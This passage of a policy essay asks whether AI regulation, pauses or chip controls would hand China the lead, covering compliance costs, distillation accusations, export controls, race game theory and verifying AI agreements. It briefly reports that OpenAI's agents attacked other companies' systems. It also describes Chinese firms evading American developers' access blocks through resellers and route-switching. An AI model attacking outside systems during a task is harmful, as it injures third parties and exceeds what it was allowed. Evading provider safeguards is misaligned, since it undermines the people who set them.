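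Even labour laws differ in their effect on innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found innovation increased in American states after they made it harder to dismiss workers, possibly because employees no longer feared that their employer would fire them and keep the profits from their ideas.

### Bradford's explanation

None of these studies tries to explain why Europe has no Google. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, blames older differences between the two economies more than strict digital rules:

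- **Market size.** Amazon could sell English-language books to the whole United States, while a European bookseller would have met new languages and laws at each border.
- **Capital.** European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but need American investors later. American pension funds and universities have been freer to invest in risky companies.
- **Bankruptcy.** European law punishes failure more harshly, which discourages ambitious projects.
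- **Migration.** Immigrants helped found 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups.
- **Labour.** California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so ideas spread quickly between companies.

The Californian example also shows that less regulation is not always better for competitiveness, since the state helps its technology industry by restricting what employers can demand of workers.

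Bradford doesn't measure how much each cause contributes, and other legal scholars reply that Europe already had stricter privacy and liability rules when the American giants were starting. But the investment figures support her, because the gap is much larger than the GDPR's estimated effect. In 2025 European AI companies raised about 7% as much private investment as American ones. If the GDPR had cut European investment by 26.1%, they would have raised about 10% as much without it. The first results of Jia and colleagues imply a larger cut, of about half, but even then Europe would have raised only 15% as much without the GDPR.

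Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the AI Act. The Spanish think tank considers the delay understandable, but argues that it weakens the EU's credibility as a rule-maker without providing the scale, capital or technological autonomy that Europe needs.

### The disputed price of the AI Act

It is too early to measure the AI Act's effects in the same way. Its main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The debate therefore relies on forecasts of compliance costs, and the best-known one is probably much too high.

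In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, announced that the proposed law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The figures came from a study for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which objected to how Mueller had used them. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the calculation went wrong as follows:

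1. CEPS had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system.
2. Mueller applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. CEPS assumed that these make up 10% of the total, which would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.
3. The 17% also assumes that a company meets none of the requirements already. Most companies check that their products are accurate whether or not a law requires it, so the true figure should be lower still.

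ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller had said, before CEPS published these objections, that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. That is a fair point. When the Munich initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, a third expected to be classed as high-risk. If a third of all investment were high-risk, the estimate would be about €10 billion. But start-ups that worry about a law may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and many respondents were guessing at definitions that lawmakers later changed.

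The €400,000 seems to combine two numbers from CEPS: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a documented procedure for checking products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has such a system doesn't pay the setup cost. Researchers still cite the disputed numbers, for instance in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). A newer estimate from the German AI Association, which represents companies that would have to pay, puts the cost at €300,000 a year, mostly for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

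The European Commission expected its Omnibus proposal to save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than Meta's capital spending over two days. The Commission also acknowledged that compliance is disproportionately hard for smaller companies.

### The same law for a giant and a start-up

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what the rules would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. The estimate covers a team of five working for several months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The table compares this estimate with the budget of a small firm that sells one high-risk system and has to set up quality management from scratch.

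| | Compliance cost | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model about five times the size of GPT-4 | €1.4 million | €1,993 million invested | 0.07% |
| GPT-4 | €1.0 million | €457 million invested | 0.22% |
| Firm with €10 million in sales | €0.4 million in the first year | €10 million | 4% |
| Start-up with €1 million in sales | €0.4 million in the first year | €1 million | 40% |

The burden of compliance varies so much because most of the work doesn't grow with the budget. A start-up has to complete much the same paperwork as a company with a thousand times its revenue. Between the smallest and largest models that The Future Society considered, investment rises 33-fold, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

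These estimates are rough. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, and it based its calculation on a draft of the law. It also counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. If only a quarter of GPT-4's hardware cost were attributed to that model, compliance costs would rise to 0.7% of the investment. But frontier models have become much more expensive since 2023, which makes the share smaller unless testing costs have grown as fast.

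Some of the cost of compliance also comes from work that companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the EU's draft safety code with documents from over a dozen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists the existing practices relevant to each measure. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities mainly has to document what it does.

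### Money, time and capability

A rule can cost a frontier developer far more by delaying a model's release than through compliance spending. Suppose a model would earn €200 million a month for ten months before a better one replaces it. A two-month delay would lose the developer €400 million, nearly 300 times the €1.4 million compliance cost in the table. Whether a rule weakens a country therefore depends on what it requires developers to do, including whether they must delay a release.

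| Effect of the rule | Example | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Raises costs | Technical documentation under the AI Act | Small companies |
| Delays release | China's security review of public chatbots | Companies whose products soon become outdated, and customers who have to wait |
| Limits capability | A cap on the compute that a developer may use to train a model | The developers with the best models |

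A limit on capability directly reduces a country's technical lead. A delay before release doesn't have to, because the developer can use the finished model in its own research and train the next one while it waits, though it loses revenue and customer feedback. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, however, would slow research itself.

The delayed launches in Europe mostly affected customers. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information. European iPhone users got Apple's AI features about five months after Americans did, and Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) links Meta's decision to withhold a model to a policy environment shaped by the AI Act, but Meta made that decision before any of the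 Act's duties applied.

In each case the company had an equally good model and sold or published it elsewhere. European businesses lost time they could have used to learn and adapt, which could matter if power comes from widespread use of AI, but European competitors briefly faced one fewer rival. The companies' explanations call for some caution, because a company that opposes a law has a reason to make its customers feel the law's effects.

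China requires approval for public chatbots, though not for training models, and its best models have still usually stayed within months of the American ones. A shortage of compute is a more obvious reason for the remaining lag than the approval process. China's experience is limited evidence, because its internet companies grew large under much looser rules, but it makes it hard to argue that every approval process would let a rival take the lead.

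### California's SB 53

California has provided the most direct test of a frontier safety law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They don't need the state's permission to train or release a model, but they must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

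In the first 11 months of California's SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI released several generations of stronger models. The American lead over China on the Artificial Analysis index grew, contrary to any expectation that the law would end it within a year. The longest government-imposed delays, of 19 and 12 days, came from the federal government.

It is harder to tell whether the law had a small effect. Most of the leading American developers are in California, and the law also covers outside companies that offer their models there, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with. A delay of a week or two would be undetectable in a year when AI advanced this fast. The law also required little that was new to companies such as OpenAI, which already had a safety framework. SB 53 is therefore good evidence that transparency rules place little burden on frontier developers, but it doesn't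 show how burdensome mandatory testing or a limit on training would be.

### Trust, legal certainty and fewer incidents

Supporters of regulation argue that it also helps industry, partly because people will use AI more if they trust it. Evidence from the GDPR gives this little support. Apps did become less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend, but Janßen and colleagues estimate that total app use will fall by about 31% in the long run. Jia and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals adopted fewer electronic records in American states whose privacy laws restricted how they shared patient information. The same research found that a 10% increase in adoption could prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. AI may be different, because a business that fears an expensive mistake has more reason to want an independent test than someone downloading a free game.

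The evidence for legal certainty is better. In the survey of German app developers, 36% said they didn't know enough about the GDPR's details, and one developer had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. The Commission also warned that late standards for the AI Act could raise costs and slow innovation. This is evidence that clear rules are better than vague ones, but a company may still prefer no rule at all, provided it trusts lawmakers not to introduce one later.

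Fewer incidents would be the most valuable benefit of regulation, but also the hardest to measure. In its first year, SB 53 didn't prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking other companies' systems. It may have made companies more careful or more open about such failures, but a duty to report incidents also raises the number of known incidents, even if AI is getting safer. Testing would need only a small effect to pay for itself. For a €1.4 million test, reducing the chance of a €1 billion accident by 0.14 percentage points would be enough. Regulators would need years of consistent incident reports to find out whether tests achieve even that.

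## Whether slowing down alone would hand over the lead

A rule or pause that delays American developers would give China the lead only if Chinese developers kept up their speed. House Speaker Johnson assumes they would. The analysis that compared China to a water skier behind an American speedboat assumes they would slow down too. Both assumptions are partly right, because Chinese developers get several kinds of help from American ones, and an American slowdown would end some kinds sooner than others.

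### What a follower gets from the leader

Distillation is the most direct kind of help. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved an Alibaba model in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages. Once they had an answer, they could reuse it as often as they liked.

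A follower also learns what is possible. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason at length, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek still had to work out a method, but it already knew that one existed. Followers can also learn methods from published research, and hackers can steal those that companies try to keep secret. Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips.

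Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down. They are probably right in the long run, but the effect would be delayed. A Chinese developer seven months behind would still have seven months of American releases to learn from, and could keep training on its own chips. It could catch up at close to its usual speed, and would lose most of the help only once it drew level and had to work out for itself what to try next.

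Treasury Secretary Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026): "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If Bessent were right, the United States could slow down indefinitely without China overtaking it, and Johnson's worry would be unfounded. But a developer can copy other people's models and do original research at the same time.

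### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September, the day Bessent spoke, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls this copying, known as distillation, the "core" of the companies' AI strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies say the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

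The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how these companies gained access. American developers restrict use from China, so the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among staff, and their software switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies advise American developers to look for accounts with suspiciously heavy use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

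The advisory states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind.

The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot therefore had a few weeks at most to collect the data and train on it, and presumably used it to improve a model that it had largely built already.

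China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". But an American official quoted by AsiaOne said that Chinese regulators, in private talks in Chengdu in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments. A complete denial is hard to maintain because Alibaba's researchers have published a paper on using GPT-4 to generate training material, although the paper doesn't prove that Alibaba got its access by deception.

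### How much distillation explains

The American official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a percentage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the advisory doesn't measure how much Chinese AI owes to distillation, and neither do Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude.

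Ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek's V3 learned from in its initial training, but even that small a share could matter. Developers use copied answers mostly in later training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model a skill. The researchers in Shanghai needed fewer than 11,000 examples.

Even if the American official is right, Chinese developers might not slow down much without distillation. Suppose Chinese models gain 12 points in a year and American models gain ten, so the gap narrows by two. If distillation contributed two of the 12 points, it would explain all of the narrowing. Without it, Chinese models would still have gained ten points, 83% as many.

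If American companies managed to stop distillation, Chinese models would probably fall further behind. But their developers would then depend less on new American models, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. The Shanghai researchers described the same trade-off for Chinese developers, warning that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

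### Chip controls since 2022

Slowing American research would not reduce China's supply of chips, so Amodei and others who want to slow down also want stricter export controls. The United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chinese buyers need a licence for the most advanced AI chips, and Washington presumes it will refuse |
| November 2023 | The limits become stricter, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
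| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and covers some models' weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms that foreign subsidiaries still need licences |
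| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for chips used in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to keep China from modernising its armed forces with American technology. The Diffusion Rule, summarised in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), was much broader and annoyed both American allies and the industry. When the Trump administration abandoned it, companies could no longer be sure whether, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence. Chinese companies may have acquired Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips because of this uncertainty, according to Quartz (2026). The department took a year to issue guidance, described in Crowell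 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirming that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout.

Meanwhile Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include a sufficient supply of chips for American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

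In December 2026, ChinaTechNews published a critical account of this system, apparently a repost of a Fortune commentary. It said officials had approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, although all four are on the Pentagon's register of firms tied to the Chinese military. Epoch AI estimated that the smuggled third of China's AI compute was equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies a total equivalent to about two million. If Nvidia delivered all the approved chips and each was about as powerful as an H100, these legal sales would exceed the smuggled compute and increase China's total by nearly half.

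### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can train models on chips they don't own. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, have rented computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that the industry took to mean export controls didn't cover remote access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The US Commerce Department addressed remote access to chips on 15 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ChinaTechNews objects that the rule covers supplying the chips but not renting access to them. The details mostly support this objection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data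 centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. But data centres that already exceed this threshold must also get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service, so the rule covers some existing rentals.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there might end up in China. A bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate hadn't passed it by December.

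It is hard to measure what the chip controls have achieved. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but American companies also have far more money, so the controls explain only part of the difference. Despite the controls, Chinese developers were only about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025. The lag might have been shorter without controls, but nobody can observe how those developers would have done if China had been free to buy any chip it wanted. The November rule is too new to explain why the American lead had grown by December.

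### Why Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses the fear of China overtaking the United States to argue for selling chips to China. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, which makes switching expensive. If Nvidia can't sell to Chinese developers, Huawei gets the customers, revenue and experience. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the same case in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

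There is good evidence that the controls have driven customers away. Huang called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese suppliers have gained much of what Nvidia lost, and Tencent's response to the November rule could give them more. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest in whether the controls are seen as a failure. Huang told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws, but the commentary on ChinaTechNews claims that $10 billion worth of its restricted chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

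Anthropic wants to deny China the chips because compute is what Chinese developers most lack. In his November essay, Amodei supported both AI safety talks with Beijing and "holding the line on export controls". Huawei produces so much less processing power than Nvidia that it can't come close to replacing the chips China would otherwise buy. Xi's 2018 speech also shows that China was seeking self-reliance long before the main controls, so selling it more chips probably wouldn't make Beijing give up on Huawei.

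Nvidia and Anthropic are mostly concerned with different periods. A chip sold in 2026 can help train a model in 2027, whereas a chip industry that could replace Nvidia will take much longer to build. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development within two years should worry more about chip sales than about a rival industry, and the reverse holds for someone who expects decades of commercial competition.

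China's dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage only if it can credibly threaten to cut China off. That threat is more credible when chips are rented rather than sold, because a data centre's owner can lock out a customer, while Nvidia can't repossess an H200 in Beijing. If Washington wanted China to depend on American technology, it would therefore have reason to encourage renting, which it has just restricted.

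### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and stops completely for *d* months, while the follower keeps a share *k* of its usual speed. The follower makes *kd* months of progress during the pause, so the remaining lead is

*L* − *kd*.

The leader keeps its lead as long as the pause is shorter than *L*/*k*. The American government's testers put the lead at about eight months in April 2026 and six in July. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The table shows how many months of lead remain after a complete stop. A negative number means China is ahead.

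| Lead at the start | Stop of 3 months, China at full speed | Stop of 3 months, China at half speed | Stop of 12 months, China at full speed | Stop of 12 months, China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 months | 5 | 6.5 | −4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 9 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 |

A three-month stop doesn't hand over the lead in any of these cases. A year-long stop does if China keeps its full speed and the lead is shorter than 12 months. Johnson's warning is therefore reasonable for a long moratorium and much less so for a safety test that takes a few weeks.

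Most proposals would slow development rather than stop it. If the leader continues at a fraction *m* of its normal speed, the remaining lead is *L* − (*k* − *m*)*d*. If American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers work at 80%, an eight-month lead shrinks to 4.4 months. If Chinese developers also drop to half speed, the lead stays at eight months however long the slowdown lasts.

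In practice *k* would change during a pause, because copying gets harder as the follower runs out of better models to copy. For example, the United States might have an eight-month lead and stop completely for 12 months, while China moves at 80% of its usual speed until it draws level and at 40% afterwards. China would catch up after ten months and end the pause 0.8 months ahead. If it kept moving at 80% throughout, it would end 1.6 months ahead.

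Being overtaken might not be permanent either, since American companies could study any Chinese models with published weights. But the formula counts every month equally, and a month could matter far more if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

### One company slowing down

When one American company pauses, the United States still leads China by at least as much as the next American company does. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of China and OpenAI is six. Even if Anthropic stopped forever, the United States would be six months ahead as long as OpenAI kept its pace. Anthropic has more to lose than the country does, because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei.

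Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model probably set the United States back very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the pause, as Amodei said it would for smaller projects. Researchers can therefore keep finding better methods to use when the main training run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

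The estimated delay of two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. That is disappointing for people who hoped the pause would make AI safer, but it is also a good answer to the claim that the pause helps China. The estimate does not include what Anthropic did for safety in the meantime.

Anthropic's other measure, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, would have a larger effect. Lifland projects that if the company kept this up the whole time AI was accelerating its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is larger because the company delays its main training run only once but would repeat the wait with every new model, and each late improvement would delay the next.

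### One rule, or a whole country

A law could impose a longer wait on every American company. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay automated research by about two months and automated white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. They assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even five months is less than most estimates of the American lead. A rule that only requires companies to publish a safety framework needn't delay research.

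In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a much bigger slowdown. They would let a company spend at most 15% of its compute on making its models more capable, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That delay could use up the whole American lead if China did not slow down. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a colleague (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally combine a cap, which works immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect later.

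Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall, because its real advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. Larsen and Dean's example, in which a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, helps to test this. If that share is typical of both countries, and the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, then the United States has 5.76 units for this research and China has 0.64. Capping the American share at 15% would leave the United States with 1.35 units, still about twice China's amount.

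But American companies don't share their compute. If four of them divided the 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.34, about half of what China would have if Beijing combined its companies' efforts. Parrack discusses this possibility and the danger that export controls fail while the United States is moving slowly. Chips matter more under a cap because a few large smuggled or licensed shipments could close a two-to-one gap but not a nine-to-one gap.

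Lifland doubts that even the whole American lead would give enough time to reduce the risk to a very low level, which he expects would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause first and then use the pause to negotiate with China.

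## Whether rivals can slow down by agreement

If the United States slowed down for longer than its lead lasted, it would fall behind unless China slowed down too. The fourth premise of the falling-behind argument is that China wouldn't slow down. Hostile countries have limited their weapons before, mostly when each could check on the other. On AI, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has offered to slow down.

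### From a prisoner's dilemma to a question of trust

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival also races. It would therefore gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, even if it fully trusted its rival to comply.

These payoffs ignore the danger to the country that races. If racing has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster, such as losing control of AI, that is as bad for the racer as losing the race, then racing alone is worth 2 on average and a mutual race is worth 1. This calculation treats the numbers as amounts instead of rankings.

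| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| The country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, which game theorists call an assurance game. If its rival holds back, each side now does better by holding back too (3) than by racing (2), so neither wants to cheat. But each may still race because it suspects that the other will.

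The more dangerous a race is, the less trust a country needs. Let *r* be the chance of disaster and *p* the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 3*p* on average, while racing earns 4(1 − *r*)*p* + 2(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

*p* > 2(1 − *r*)/(1 + 2*r*).

| Chance that racing ends in disaster | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | Racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back |
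| 25% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 25% |

If the risk is below 25%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. That threshold falls if winning is worth less. If racing alone earned only 3.2 because rivals would soon copy the winner, a risk of just over 6% would make mutual restraint more attractive.

The argument that "we cannot fall behind" also fails if a disaster would be sufficiently worse than losing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic safety researcher who saw a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans over the next decade. If racing alone carried that risk, a government would prefer mutual restraint if it thought the gap between extinction and losing was more than one and a half times the gap between losing and winning.

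An agreement to slow down requires both governments to see the danger. If Beijing puts the risk at 50% and Washington puts it at 10%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race in response. Trump compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. These statements don't suggest a shared view of the risk, though public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe.

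Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still choose restraint if inspectors catch cheating quickly. Suppose the original payoffs are monthly, and a country cheats for three months before its rival finds out and starts racing too. Compared with continued restraint, the cheating country gains 3 in total and then loses 1 a month, so it is worse off overall from the seventh month. This deterrent fails if a three-month advantage is enough to win permanently. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very rapidly therefore has more reason both to want a deal and to fear that the other side will cheat.

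### What nuclear arms control required

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing nuclear material, starting with the uranium mines. It would also send inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working.

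Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin might not have accepted any plan that opened his country to inspectors, but even more trusting governments would have struggled to agree on who should go first.

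AI raises the same problem. Amodei wants global limits as the last of his three steps. The chip controls would still be in place, so China would be agreeing to limits while it was behind and short of chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each country used its own satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. But satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a silo. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew much larger within the limits.

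Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, was much less successful. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

### What inspectors could check in AI

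AI chips are easier to count than algorithms, so most proposals for verifying an agreement start with hardware.

| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Record them as they leave the few factories that make them, and track where they go | Smuggle chips, or hide ones it already has |
| Large data centres | Look for buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite photographs | Spread the work over many smaller sites |
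| Large training runs | Monitor the chips, interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Disguise training as ordinary use of a model |
| Better algorithms | No reliable method | Carry on with research in private |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Even if each method had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, and a government that can fool one method might be able to fool several.

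Inspectors also have to learn whether a country is keeping to the limit without learning how its models work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends an early start on data centres that both sides trust. One could work like this:

1. The developer's computers keep a coded record of a training run.
2. Inspectors choose a few short stretches at random.
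3. The trusted data centre repeats the calculations for those stretches.
4. Inspectors learn only whether the results match the record and whether the run stayed within the limit.

The paper also names the hardest problems, including chip owners who want to hide what their chips are doing, training spread over many sites, and progress in algorithms. Better algorithms would weaken any limit on compute, much as putting extra warheads on each missile weakened the limit on launchers. If developers doubled their efficiency every year, a training run at the legal limit in 2029 would achieve as much as a run four times that size in 2027.

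Counting chips would be hard at first too. For an accurate count, China would have to declare its smuggled chips, which would show Washington where US export controls had failed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, draws on research into checking a chip's location. Location checks would help more with new chips than with those already hidden.

An agreement reached in 2027 would have to rely mainly on satellites, declared data centres and people. These might be enough to limit the largest training runs, but not to slow research in general.

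### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first AI talks in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

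Trade negotiators took charge of the dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade consultations in September. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this arrangement was practical because the trade teams already met often, but they expected the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. That makes it easier for China to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, a request Washington has been unwilling to grant.

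Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American wording, reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence".

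Neither text obliges either government to report anything. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. By contrast, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the equipment at each end and the route of the cable.

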